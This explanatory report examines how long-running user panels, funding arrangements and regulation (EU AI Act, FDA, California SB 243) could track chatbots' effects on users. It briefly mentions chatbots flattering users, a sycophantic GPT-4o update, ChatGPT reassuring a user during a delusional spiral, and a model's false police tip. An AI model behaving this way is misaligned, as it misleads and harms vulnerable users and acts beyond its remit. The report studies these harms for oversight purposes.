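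OpenAI removed personal details from the text and audio before passing the conversations to MIT. This protected participants, who might have mentioned their address or their doctor's name, but it left the university relying on the company's copy. OpenAI also knew which accounts belonged to the study, because it had supplied them. It had a good reason to do so, since two-thirds of the participants used voice modes with special instructions, while the text group had ChatGPT's default behaviour. There is no sign that OpenAI gave anyone a version altered to make the company look better, but the arrangement gave MIT no easy way to check.

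The British trial was the most independent of the model's maker. Meta publishes Llama's weights, so the researchers could download, alter and run the model themselves. They have also put their data and code online. But they say the model is several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading systems. The student study falls in between. The researchers held the conversation data and chose the questions, but they could not access the memory features in OpenAI's app.

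The disclosures are uneven. Fang and colleagues thank a statistician and two reviewers but name no funder, although the listed affiliations show that four of the authors work for OpenAI. The preprint of the British trial has no funding or competing-interest statement. One of its senior authors is also affiliated with Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models. This doesn't undermine the results, but a competing-interest statement should mention it.

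AI companies do publish unwelcome findings about their own products. OpenAI staff co-authored a paper that linked heavier use of ChatGPT with loneliness and dependence. Google DeepMind reported that, after five days of advice from a chatbot, people in two of its three study groups were less comfortable asking other people for advice. But outsiders can't know how many similar studies went unpublished.

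### A panel during development

The Spring Health trial shows how a company can use a panel before a product is finished. Between September and November 2025, it recruited three successive groups, totaling 125 people, from dscout, an online panel whose members often give feedback on apps. Each participant had at least mild anxiety or depression and used a prototype chatbot for two weeks. Staff revised the chatbot between groups.

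People in the first group wanted more guidance on how long a session should last, so the company introduced timed sessions. Some people in the next two groups then complained that the timer cut them off mid-discussion. Participants also rated the replies as less personal after a week than after their first session, and many found them repetitive. The repetition probably wouldn't have shown up in a single short session, and the timer problem wouldn't have shown up with only one group.

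The trial provides much weaker evidence that the chatbot improves people's health. Average depression scores fell by 1.3 points on a 24-point scale, and anxiety scores fell by about the same amount. But the trial had no comparison group, and Spring Health recruited people because they had symptoms. Symptoms come and go, so people who join during a bad spell tend to feel better two weeks later anyway (regression to the mean). This could also explain why the people with the worst symptoms improved most, a result the paper presents as promising. Graupensperger acknowledges the problem but still concludes that the chatbot can deliver "measurable short-term symptom improvement".

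The safety result needs the same caution. Software flagged conversations from ten participants, and clinicians who read them decided none of the ten needed a phone call. But the company had excluded anyone with recent suicidal thoughts, a serious mental illness or a current therapist. Of the 3,406 people who completed the screening, only 184 were eligible. The company was right to keep vulnerable people away from an untested prototype, but as a result the trial provides almost no evidence about the users most likely to come to harm.

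Spring Health paid for the whole trial, including staff time. All eight authors work for the company and own shares in it. They disclose this but oddly describe these interests as "outside the submitted work". Outsiders can request the numerical data on certain conditions, but the company will not make the transcripts public. None of this makes the trial improper, since a company should test its prototypes. The findings about timers and repetition are useful regardless of who paid for them, but the claim about symptoms needs an independent trial.

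### Funding and results in medicine

The best evidence on whether funding affects results comes from a review for Cochrane, an organisation that evaluates medical research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who had paid for them. Manufacturer-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to report that the product worked (95 percent interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 independently funded studies reported that a product worked, one would expect about 64 out of 100 manufacturer-funded studies to do so.

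Manufacturer-funded studies also had conclusions that matched their results less often, with a ratio of 0.83. Spring Health's conclusion about symptoms may be a mild example.

Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is an industry bias which the standard quality checks miss. Manufacturer-funded studies were about as good as others at assigning patients randomly, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. The review does not show that companies falsify data. A company could instead compare its drug with a weak rival, for example, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Part of the gap could also be innocent, if companies mostly pay for large trials of products that already look likely to work.

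The review also does not justify dismissing an individual study because of its funder. Even if bias explained the whole gap, 50 of those 64 favourable studies would have been favourable anyway. Merck itself ran the trial that led it to withdraw rofecoxib.

The review is least informative about harms, which matter most for a panel. Only four papers compared how studies reported harms, and the ratio of 1.37 had a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so the effect of funding could be in either direction. Chatbots also differ from drugs, and nobody has done a comparable count for AI studies. It seems reasonable to expect some similar bias in AI studies, but not to apply the review's figure of 1.27 to them.

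### What only the company can provide

An outside team can't give people an unreleased model, so the company has to take part if the aim is to find out before launch whether a new version of Harbour distresses people who were attached to the old one. The company also knows which version answered each message, what hidden instructions the model received and what was in the memory profile. Without that information, the organisers could see that Harbour began flattering Dana in week six but would struggle to find out why.

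Company logs also include heavy users, whom trials rarely reach. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. The companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), combines the trial with OpenAI's logs and calls the two methods highly complementary. That seems right, since the logs could show what heavy use looks like when nobody has assigned it.

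The company can also fix what a panel finds. Spring Health changed its prototype within weeks, whereas university researchers who find the same fault can only publish a paper and hope the company acts on it.

These are strong reasons for the company to supply the product and the technical records, but it can do that without choosing the members or approving the results. For Harbour, the organisers could ask for a list of code numbers for everyone who started using it in a given week, including people who have since quit, and pick 4,000 at random. The company would send the invitations, so it wouldn't have to hand over any names. People who wanted to join would sign up on the organisers' website, and the organisers would enrol 200 of them without telling the company which. The company could still treat all 4,000 accounts better than the rest, but that would be expensive, and a comparison with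 ordinary accounts might reveal the difference.

This blinding conflicts with full access to logs, because a company that looks up 200 accounts learns who the panel members are. The organisers could request coded records for all 4,000 people, but most of them would not have agreed to that. The better compromise is probably to wait until the panel has finished and then request only the members' records, with their consent.

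### Registering the plan

Preregistration means publishing the outcomes and the analysis plan before collecting the data. Fang, Kirk, Akbulut and their colleagues all did this. Readers can therefore see that Akbulut and colleagues' planned test of over-reliance, which counted the impossible suggestions people accepted from the chatbot, found no effect of personalisation. An extra analysis suggested that people accepted a larger number of plausible suggestions from the chatbot with memory, but the team labelled it exploratory and did not correct it for the number of tests they ran.

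Registration also leaves a public record of unpublished work. Kirk and colleagues tested whether their chatbots could sway people's moral views and persuade them to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. They plan to report those results in a separate paper, and readers of the registered plan know to look for it.

Preregistration does not guarantee a sound analysis. The OpenAI and MIT trial was preregistered, yet the first version of its paper reported effects of the assigned conditions that the revised version does not. A registered plan can also describe a panel too small to find anything. Harbour's organisers should therefore register the smallest harm they expect to be able to detect and a date by which they will publish whatever they find.

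### Pooling the money

If several companies pay into one fund, no single company can threaten to cancel a study of its own product. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, began in 1980 with half its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from carmakers. AI developers could pay into a similar fund in proportion to their number of users.

FRAME has some of these features. Virginia State University hosts it, and Civitaas Insights, with which Schwartz and Waters are affiliated, manages it. Schwartz also worked on NIST's plan for the ARIA pilot. Large remote panels would do realistic tasks with commercial systems and record what they did with the answers, including when they ignored them or gave up. A script would run the same tasks so researchers could see where its results differ from those of real people. Sponsors could pay for trials of particular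 systems, for specialised panels of teachers or nurses, or for access to detailed results.

Schwartz and Waters promise a strict firewall under which sponsors may fund studies and ask questions, but the university's policies govern methods, analysis and publication. The rule is good, but their own examples show how hard it would be to apply. Sponsors from the transport industry might help design the test scenarios, and FRAME would "collaborate" with sponsors to put together specialised panels. A sponsor could therefore influence who takes part and what they do without taking any part in the analysis. An organisation that depends on paid sponsorship also has a reason to keep its sponsors happy.

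Much depends on the sponsors, because a hospital deciding whether to buy a chatbot wants to hear about its faults, while the chatbot's maker may not. FRAME seems to be aimed mainly at buyers, which is encouraging. But its panels would work through set scenarios, partly because it would be unethical to study severe emotional dependence directly, so they would not show what people like Dana do with Harbour late at night. The white paper describes a plan that has no trial results yet, so nobody can judge whether the firewall works.

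### Donated conversations and legal rights

Users can bypass the company by downloading their own chats and giving them to researchers. Much of the best evidence on delusional spirals came from donated logs. Donation lets panel members keep their ordinary accounts and gives the organisers a copy the company hasn't edited. However, a download may leave out the hidden instructions and the memory profile that the model received. Hwang and colleagues also found that many people decline to share their chats even for extra pay. Chats also contain the secrets of other people, who haven't consented to sharing them.

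Panel members should be able to change their minds about sharing their data. Google DeepMind told participants the purpose of its study at the end, then let them request permanent deletion of their data. One participant's data was deleted this way, so a panel need not lose much data by offering the choice.

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can obtain the personal data that a company holds about them and, in many cases, transfer the data they supplied to another organization in a usable format. A panel could help two hundred members make these requests, though each member would have to make their own.

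Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a separate right to obtain data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. The right applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it would not cover a small companion app even if its users were strongly attached to it.

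Neither law entitles anyone to test an unreleased model, so the organisers need a contract with the company. The most important clause covers publication. The company could reasonably have thirty days to check a draft for security flaws and users' personal details, but it should have no power to stop the paper.

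## What does a panel cost in money, time and risk to its members?

Researchers rarely publish what they spent on staff or clinicians, but they usually publish what they paid participants.

| Study | What participants did | Payment | Cost per person who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five sessions averaging 26 minutes | $20 an hour and a $4 bonus | about $47 |
| Jain and colleagues | Two weeks of ordinary use and a survey, about five hours in all | $75 gift card | $75 |
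| Fang and colleagues | At least five minutes of chat a day for 28 days, with daily and weekly surveys | $100 for completing the study | $100 |
| Kirk and colleagues | Twenty conversations of 5 to 10 minutes, with surveys | £12 an hour, with bonuses for completed weeks | £20 to £40 for the conversations alone |

### The price of a larger panel

At $47 each, the 992 people in Google DeepMind's analysis cost about $47,000, but the company must have spent a good deal more. It also paid 1,381 people to complete an intake survey, which took a median of 26 minutes and so cost about $12,000. It recruited through Prolific, which adds a fee to all payments and bonuses of a third for universities and non-profits and 42.857 percent for companies, according to its page *What is your pricing?* At the company rate, the total comes to about $84,000, or $85 for each person in the analysis. That excludes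 the pilot and the people who dropped out partway.

A panel looking for a rarer harm costs far more. Detecting a rise from 0.5 to 1 percent takes about 9,400 people, split between two groups. If each person completes 20 sessions of 15 minutes at $20 an hour, the organisers pay $100 a person, or $940,000 in total. The platform fee brings this to about $1.25 million for a university and $1.34 million for a company. Paying Prolific's recommended minimum of $12 an hour would reduce the payments to $564,000 before the fee, but members might be less willing to stay.

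Dropout raises the cost. If 90 percent of members finish, the organisers have to enrol about 10,400 people to get 9,400 who complete the panel. If dropouts leave halfway through on average, paying them for the sessions they completed adds about $52,000. If only 39 percent finished, as in the OpenAI and MIT trial, the organisers would have to enrol about 24,300 people and pay the dropouts nearly $750,000.

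If a panel pays only those who finish, a member who feels worse in week three would lose $100 by leaving. Paying for each session or questionnaire, with a small bonus for each completed week, gives people a reason to stay without making it expensive to quit.

Screening for the people most at risk is much cheaper than recruiting a panel large enough to include them by chance. If 4 percent of people use AI every day for companionship or emotional support, as in the British trial, an unscreened panel would need about 7,500 members to include 300 of them, and would cost $750,000 in payments. The organisers could instead give 7,500 people a three-minute screening survey at $12 an hour, which would cost $4,500, and then pay $30,000 to the 300 they want. This optimistically assumes that all 300 agree to join, but screening would still be much cheaper if many refused.

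The organisers may also want a probability sample, in which every user has a known chance of receiving an invitation. Prolific provides "representative samples" at no extra charge, but these match the population on only a few characteristics and consist of volunteers who have already signed up for paid research. For Harbour, the company's coded list of users would make random invitations cheap. The main expense would be persuading people who ignore the invitation to join, which matters because they may differ most from those who accept it.

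### A budget for Harbour

The Harbour panel has different costs because its members use the chatbot anyway. The organisers shouldn't pay for time spent chatting, since that would encourage people to chat more. They could pay each member $20 an hour for six 20-minute questionnaires ($40 in total) and $5 a week for sharing conversations ($60 over 12 weeks). Paying 200 members would cost $20,000.

Staff would cost much more, because someone would have to read every transcript each fortnight, as suggested earlier. At 250 words a minute, the two-week history of an average student in Jain and colleagues' study would take 100 minutes to read. For 200 members, that is 333 hours a fortnight, or the work of about four full-time readers.

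The staff rates in this budget are assumptions, not published prices.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to members | 200 people at $100 | $20,000 |
| Researcher and engineer | Six months each at $10,000 a month | $120,000 |
| Reading transcripts | 2,000 hours at $40 | $80,000 |
| Clinician | Ten hours a week for twelve weeks at $150 an hour | $18,000 |
| Total | | $238,000 |

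Members receive only about 8 percent of the money. Software that picks out the conversations worth reading could save most of the $80,000, although the organisers would still have to read a random sample to find out what the software misses.

The engineer is needed because long studies fail in ways that short ones don't. Long and colleagues list bug fixes, updates, recruitment, retention and private record-keeping among the difficulties that discourage researchers from running them. In the student study, 97 queries, nearly 3 percent of the total, failed because the model was unavailable or took more than a minute to answer. A member who gets an error message during an upsetting conversation may switch to another chatbot and stay there.

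If the organisers supply the chatbot, they also have to pay for the model. This is cheap at first, but the cost grows faster than the conversation because the model processes the whole history again with every message:

*text processed ≈ number of messages × final length of the history ÷ 2*

For the average student, with 90 messages and a final history of 34,416 tokens, the model processes about 1.5 million tokens in total. At an illustrative price of $1 per million, that costs about $1.50. Over twelve weeks at the same pace, the number of messages and the length of the history would both be six times as large, so the model would process 36 times as much text, at a cost of about $56 a member. A memory system that sends only summaries would cost less. Harbour's members use their own accounts, so the organisers would pay nothing.

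### Results that arrive after the model has gone

The time a panel takes may be a more serious problem than the money. OpenAI moved ChatGPT users to GPT-5 in August 2025 and released GPT-5.1 in November. A twelve-week panel that began the day GPT-5 launched would have ended around the time GPT-5.1 came out.

Analysis and writing take longer still. Kirk and colleagues ran all their studies between 1 April and 25 June 2025, but the current version of their paper cites OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.1, so that version appeared at least four months after the last session. If Harbour's maker releases a new version every three months and the organisers take as long as Kirk and colleagues did, the third version will be out before the results on the first are published.

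Organisers can avoid much of this delay by writing their analysis software before the first wave, so that they have basic results within days of each wave. They can then send urgent findings to the company without waiting for a paper.

Results about an old version can also remain useful. Jain and colleagues used histories from a version of GPT 4.1 Mini dated 14 April 2025 to test GPT 5.1, which OpenAI released seven months later. Findings about people may last longer than findings about a model, since a user who becomes attached to one friendly chatbot will probably respond similarly to the next. But a fault or a clean result in one version may not carry over to its successor.

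### Early access, standing panels and staged release

The company could give a panel the new version before general release, which would catch problems before they reached millions of people. A company that releases a model every three months is unlikely to hold each one back for another three, so four weeks is more realistic. A four-week panel would still be useful, because the trials described earlier found changes in attachment and social contact within two to four weeks, but it would miss slower changes. The company would first have to run its ordinary safety tests, so that panel members aren't exposed to dangers those tests could catch, such as a model that gives out overdose instructions.

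A standing panel saves recruitment time. Its members stay for a year or more and move to each new version, so the organisers already know how they were doing before the update. This design is also the best suited to detecting members' grief after an update. Paying 2,000 members $20 an hour to complete a ten-minute questionnaire every fortnight would cost about $173,000 a year.

A member who becomes isolated three weeks after an update may be showing the effects of the previous version. The organisers could address this by moving a random half of the panel to the new version immediately and the other half four weeks later. With 1,000 people in each half, they could expect to detect a rise from 5 to a little over 8 percent in the share of members experiencing some harm, if the rise occurred within those four weeks. The company would have to keep the old version running during that time. The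 organisers would also need to replace some members regularly, since people who have answered 26 questionnaires are no longer typical users.

In a staged release, a small share of users get the new version first, and the company extends it to others if nothing goes wrong. Panel members could be in the first group. If they start four weeks before everyone else, a harm that takes ten weeks to appear will show up in the panel when most users are in week six. The company would then have up to four weeks to fix the problem before it became common, without having delayed the release by ten weeks to find it.

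A staged release combined with a standing panel seems the most practical of these arrangements. It works only if the company agrees beforehand which results would stop the next stage, because pressure to continue will be strong once a launch is under way.

### What the British trial did to protect people

Kirk and colleagues assigned people to use friendly chatbots that the researchers suspected might make them dependent. The UK AI Security Institute and an Oxford ethics committee approved the research. Participants gave informed consent, and the researchers monitored their welfare. Participants could also press a "Report Harm" button, which ended the session and alerted the team.

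The weekly educational material was National Health Service pages for people who discussed personal topics and news coverage from several outlets for those who debated policy. At the end, the researchers gave participants a reading list and explained the study's purpose, what is known about relationships with AI, and the debate about whether AI systems are conscious.

Of the participants who gave their reflections at the end, 93.2 percent agreed that they had enjoyed the study. This is little evidence of safety, since people can enjoy something that is bad for them. Saying goodbye to the chatbot also carried some risk. Among people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8 percent felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 percent for the other versions. Organisers should test the end of a study as carefully as the beginning.

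The button works only if people realise that something is wrong. Allan Brooks believed ChatGPT's reassurances, so he would probably not have pressed it. As a safeguard that does not depend on participants' judgement, Fang and colleagues continuously monitored daily use for extreme cases. They found none. Harbour's organisers might telephone any member who chats for more than four hours a day on three consecutive days. This threshold is arbitrary, and some calls would go to people whose heavy use is harmless, such as those writing a novel.

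### Consent to recording

In the first week, Dana cannot know what she will tell Harbour in week nine. In the British trial, people who discussed personal topics said they were more comfortable sharing private thoughts than people who debated policy did. The gap grew from 4 points out of 100 in the first week to 9 in the fourth.

People may also fail to notice how much they are revealing. Akbulut and colleagues used software to count personal disclosures in each conversation. The number rose over the five days, and rose faster when the chatbot had a memory. But participants with that chatbot did not report disclosing more than the control group. The analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but it is a good reason to ask for consent again at every wave. Each request could include a few of the member's recent messages to remind them what the researchers can read.

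Harbour's members should be able to delete exchanges and withdraw their data, as people could in the student and Google DeepMind studies. Google DeepMind extended that right to people who had left early. Under the students' consent form, individual queries would also stay confidential, but the researchers could publish aggregated data. Harbour's organisers could store names separately from transcripts. Anyone who knows Dana could still recognise her from a few messages about her sister, so the organisers could also let researchers read the transcripts only on a secure system.

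Panel members also have more reason to trust a review of these arrangements when the reviewers do not work for the company that makes the chatbot, though an internal board may be just as careful. OpenAI and MIT obtained approval from an outside review board, whereas an internal board reviewed Google DeepMind's study.

### Help in a crisis

OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the same rate held for Harbour, a panel of 9,400 would include about 14 such people in any week. Even a panel of 200 would have about one case every three weeks, although several cases might involve the same person.

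A team that reads transcripts once a fortnight will find most of these messages too late. The organisers must either screen conversations every day and have a clinician available, or tell members plainly that nobody is reading their conversations in real time. The worst arrangement would leave Dana wrongly believing that someone will call if she is in danger.

To call a participant in trouble or send her help, staff need her telephone number and address. Researchers who recruit anonymously through a website don't have these. Fang and colleagues listed mental health services in the consent form and after every survey, which is sensible, but the person in trouble still has to make contact. Researchers running a panel that follows heavy users for months should probably collect emergency contacts, store them separately, and explain exactly when staff would use them.

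Helping a member also changes the results. If a clinician persuades Dana to see a doctor in week eight, her final questionnaire may look fine. The organisers should therefore record the intervention as an outcome, or good care will make Harbour appear safer than it is.

### When to stop

A panel needs rules for pausing one member's participation and for stopping the whole study. Suppose that two members out of 2,000 would normally have a psychotic episode during a twelve-week panel, and the organisers decide to stop if they see six. Chance alone would produce six or more cases only about 2 percent of the time. But if Harbour tripled the risk, raising the expected number to six, the organisers would still have a 45 percent chance of seeing five or fewer and continuing the study.

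Counting cases is therefore a poor way to protect members from rare, severe harms. If a transcript shows Harbour telling someone to stop taking medication, the organisers should contact the member and the company that day, without waiting for five more cases.

Watching people use a product they have already chosen is easier to justify than assigning them a version that researchers suspect is harmful. Observation adds little risk, and staff may notice a problem that would otherwise go unseen. But if the organisers know about a fault and keep quiet to preserve the experiment, they share responsibility for any harm it causes. When they need a randomised comparison, they can often remove the suspected cause of harm, for example by switching off the product's memory for half the members. Losing that feature can still distress someone who relies on it, so members should be able to switch it back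 on.

### What else the money would buy

The $238,000 for the Harbour panel would pay for 2,380 hours of red teaming or 238 billion model tokens. These figures again use invented prices of $100 an hour for a red teamer and $1 per million tokens for a model.

| Method | What $238,000 would buy |
|---|---|
| Red teaming | 2,380 hours, or about 3,500 attempts of 40 minutes |
| Software screening of company logs | A fortnight's conversations from nearly 7 million users |
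| Simulation | About 2,100 simulated users for twelve weeks |
| Panel | 200 real users for twelve weeks |

Simulating each user would cost about $112, slightly more than the $100 the organisers would pay a real member. This figure assumes that two models, one playing the user and one playing Harbour, each process the full history with every message. Summarising the history would make simulation much cheaper, and simulated users need no clinician.

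The panel is clearly the worst way to spend money on finding dangerous replies. Screening logs covers tens of thousands of times as many people, and when a red teamer finds a way to obtain overdose instructions, the company can fix the problem the same week. If Harbour's maker has done neither log screening nor red teaming, it should fund those first.

None of the cheaper methods would show whether Dana has stopped seeing her friends. The company could get part of the answer for less than a full panel by sending a short questionnaire to a random sample of users who agree to let it link their answers to their logs. Two ten-minute waves, twelve weeks apart, would cost about $6.70 a person, or $13,400 for 2,000 people. The questionnaire would not include the close reading or the clinical support, but it could show whether people's lives had changed enough to justify paying for both.

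## What monitoring is required after approval or certification?

Harbour's maker could run a panel voluntarily, but a certificate or official approval can make continued checking a condition of staying on sale. To certify a product, an independent organisation tests it against a published standard and issues a certificate if it conforms. The certificate covers what the organisation tested. For a kettle, that is a design that every kettle leaving the factory should match. For Harbour, it is one version of the model with one set of hidden instructions and one memory system, any of which the maker may replace within weeks.

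### Surveillance of certified products

ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products, deals with part of this problem through surveillance, which means further checks while the certificate is valid. For a kettle, the certifier might buy one from a shop, take one from the factory, or audit the factory's quality controls. Some schemes have no surveillance, but the standard requires periodic checks if the maker puts a certification mark on the product. The maker must also report changes that could affect conformity, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

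Companies can certify their management of AI under another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate lasts three years, and auditors return at least once a year. But the audits cover the company's procedures for managing risk, so Harbour's maker could pass every one even if Harbour flattered Dana.

Annual checks are too infrequent for a chatbot. The sycophantic GPT-4o update was in use for about five days in April 2025, so an inspection on a random day that year would have had little more than a 1 percent chance of finding it. A certifier can fairly test a kettle by taking another one off the shelf, but a new Harbour account has no memory of any user, so testing one wouldn't show how Harbour behaves with Dana in week nine.

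The tests in NIST's ARIA pilot could form part of a certification scheme, though GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that ARIA is not a certification programme.

### Which updates need a fresh review?

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer generally needs a new FDA review before changing software in a way that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or that makes a major change to its intended use. The manufacturer first judges whether a change needs review and records its reasons. A repair that restores the software to its approved specification usually needs no new review.

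Because AI developers change their models often, Congress allowed the FDA in 2022 to approve some changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will test and introduce each one, and assess their benefits and risks.

Suppose Harbour's maker sells a separate version, Harbour Clinic, to treat depression. Its plan might allow retraining to recognise more ways of expressing suicidal thoughts, if each new version catches at least 95 percent of the examples in a fixed test. A new memory system would fall outside that plan and probably need a new application.

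Similarly, the EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. If the system continues to learn after release, changes that the maker specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Regulators could approve a plan that required four weeks with a panel before any change to memory or tone, but neither set of rules prescribes such a plan.

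### What the laws require

None of the main rules routinely requires a company to follow the same users over time.

| Rules | Who must collect | What they collect | Must they follow the same users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider (usually the maker) | Performance data throughout the system's life; serious incidents | No |
| EU code of practice | Makers of the most advanced general-purpose models, if they sign | Evidence about large-scale risks; serious incidents | No |
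| FDA device rules | The manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Only if the FDA orders a study that needs it |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Crisis referrals and safety protocols | No |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Article 72 requires providers to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on a system's performance throughout its lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter IX Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*). The data may come from the organisations using the system or from other sources, so a panel would qualify. But the article doesn't require providers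 to follow the same users over time, so a provider could comply with data about different users every month.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

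These deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a rule like this would not have shortened the 72 days Anthropic took to find its model's false police tip. The European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance that the Act does not require reporting of incidents that are not serious. If Dana gradually stopped seeing her friends, that would probably not count as serious.

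It is unclear when the monitoring duties start to apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. However, the regulation did not postpone the chapter containing the monitoring and reporting duties. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus* therefore treats those duties as applying to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026.

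That reading follows the text, but it is hard to see whom the duties bind before the later dates. The EU postponed both the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that monitoring is meant to check. Most providers will probably treat the later dates as the real deadlines.

The Commission's guidance on serious incidents is also late. It was due by August 2025, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that the Commission had published only a draft by the time of the July amendment. The original Act also called for a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The Commission could use the monitoring guidance to recommend panels for systems that people use for months.

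An ordinary advice chatbot such as Harbour is not on the high-risk list, so these duties would not apply to it. In May 2026 the Commission reviewed the list and saw no immediate need to change it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Act's bans on certain practices would still apply to Harbour, and it would have to tell users they are talking to an AI.

If Harbour's maker also built the underlying model, the Commission's AI Office would enforce those rules. Under the July amendment, the office can demand access to a system, order a company to keep its data, and appoint independent experts and auditors. It could perhaps ask these experts to study a panel, but only to check compliance with the Act, which sets no limit on loneliness among a chatbot's users.

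The Act does allow panels before release. Providers of high-risk systems may test them in real-world conditions for up to six months, which can be extended by another six, if participants give informed consent and the provider meets other safeguards. The July amendment extended this option to AI in many regulated products. Six months would be long enough for the twelve-week Harbour panel and a follow-up.

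### The EU code for general-purpose models

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, which can power many different products. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how makers of the most advanced ones can meet their safety duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies may show compliance in other ways. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

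Signatories to the code must keep monitoring a model after release. The code suggests collecting user feedback, offering channels for reporting problems and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Signatories must also give independent evaluators adequate access to their models. An outside team could use that access for replay tests.

The code's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to a person's mental health. An incident report must also describe related patterns from monitoring, including data on near misses, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. These reports could reveal gradual changes, but only after a serious incident has occurred. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Emotional dependence is not one of them, although signatories must also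 look for other large-scale risks.

The code requires companies to define in advance the measurable levels of risk at which they will act, an approach that would suit a panel well. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that this stops a company from relaxing its standards just before a release. The weakness is that each company decides how much risk is acceptable. A panel's organisers could commit to risk levels in advance but let someone else choose them.

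### American rules for medical devices

In the United States, a chatbot that its maker sells to diagnose or treat an illness can be a medical device, while one sold for everyday advice usually isn't. Harbour Clinic would therefore fall under the FDA's rules, but Harbour probably would not, even if thousands of depressed people used it every night.

Manufacturers must tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to, normally within 30 days of learning of it. The FDA can also order further surveillance of some devices, such as those whose failure would probably have serious health consequences. An order can require the manufacturer to collect patient data for up to three years, or longer for some devices that children use. This power is the closest thing to being able to require a panel, but it applies only if the FDA chooses to use it.

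In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use and detect a decline. That November, its outside advisers discussed generative AI devices for mental health, including how to monitor them after approval. Neither step created a new requirement. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published principles for AI in drug development that call for scheduled monitoring and periodic re-evaluation, according to *How AI Can Assist With Postmarketing Changes* (Wood, 2026), but those principles don't cover devices such as Harbour Clinic.

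### California's law on companion chatbots

California's SB 243 applies to chatbots that meet people's social needs, so it is more relevant to this field than the device rules are. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. From 1 July 2027, they must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. According to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), the reports mainly cover the number of crisis referrals in the previous year and the protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data from the reports, and people injured by a violation can sue, according to the California Legislature's *SB243*.

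The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. Suppose 10,000 users of Harbour and 10,000 users of a rival each mention suicidal thoughts once in a year. Harbour recognises 9,000 of these messages and refers the users to a helpline, while the rival recognises only 2,000. The rival would report far fewer referrals and could look like the safer product.

An analysis for the California Legislature explains that the reports must not include anything that identifies users. This protects privacy, but the total, like a rate per conversation, does not show how many people were involved. An earlier version of the bill would have revealed more. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it required operators to report how often suicidal thoughts came up and whether the user or the chatbot raised them. It also required regular outside audits with a published summary, but legislators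 removed the audits before passing the law.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires regular reminders that the companion is not human and a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, but it does not require an annual report.

### The British healthcare commission

Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, the MHRA, set up a commission in 2025 to advise it on AI in healthcare. Patients and the public, healthcare professionals, healthcare providers and industry responded to its call for evidence. In each group, between 61 and 68 percent said the existing rules were not sufficient for post-market surveillance, the monitoring of products on sale, according to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026). Industry respondents were the most likely to call the rules sufficient, but only 23 percent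 did.

The 761 people and organisations that responded chose to take part, so the percentages do not represent the public or the industry as a whole. They also measure opinion, not how often monitoring fails. Industry's agreement is the most interesting result, because 65 percent of industry respondents also said that the rules as a whole restrict innovation. The two views are consistent if companies would accept more monitoring in return for quicker approval.

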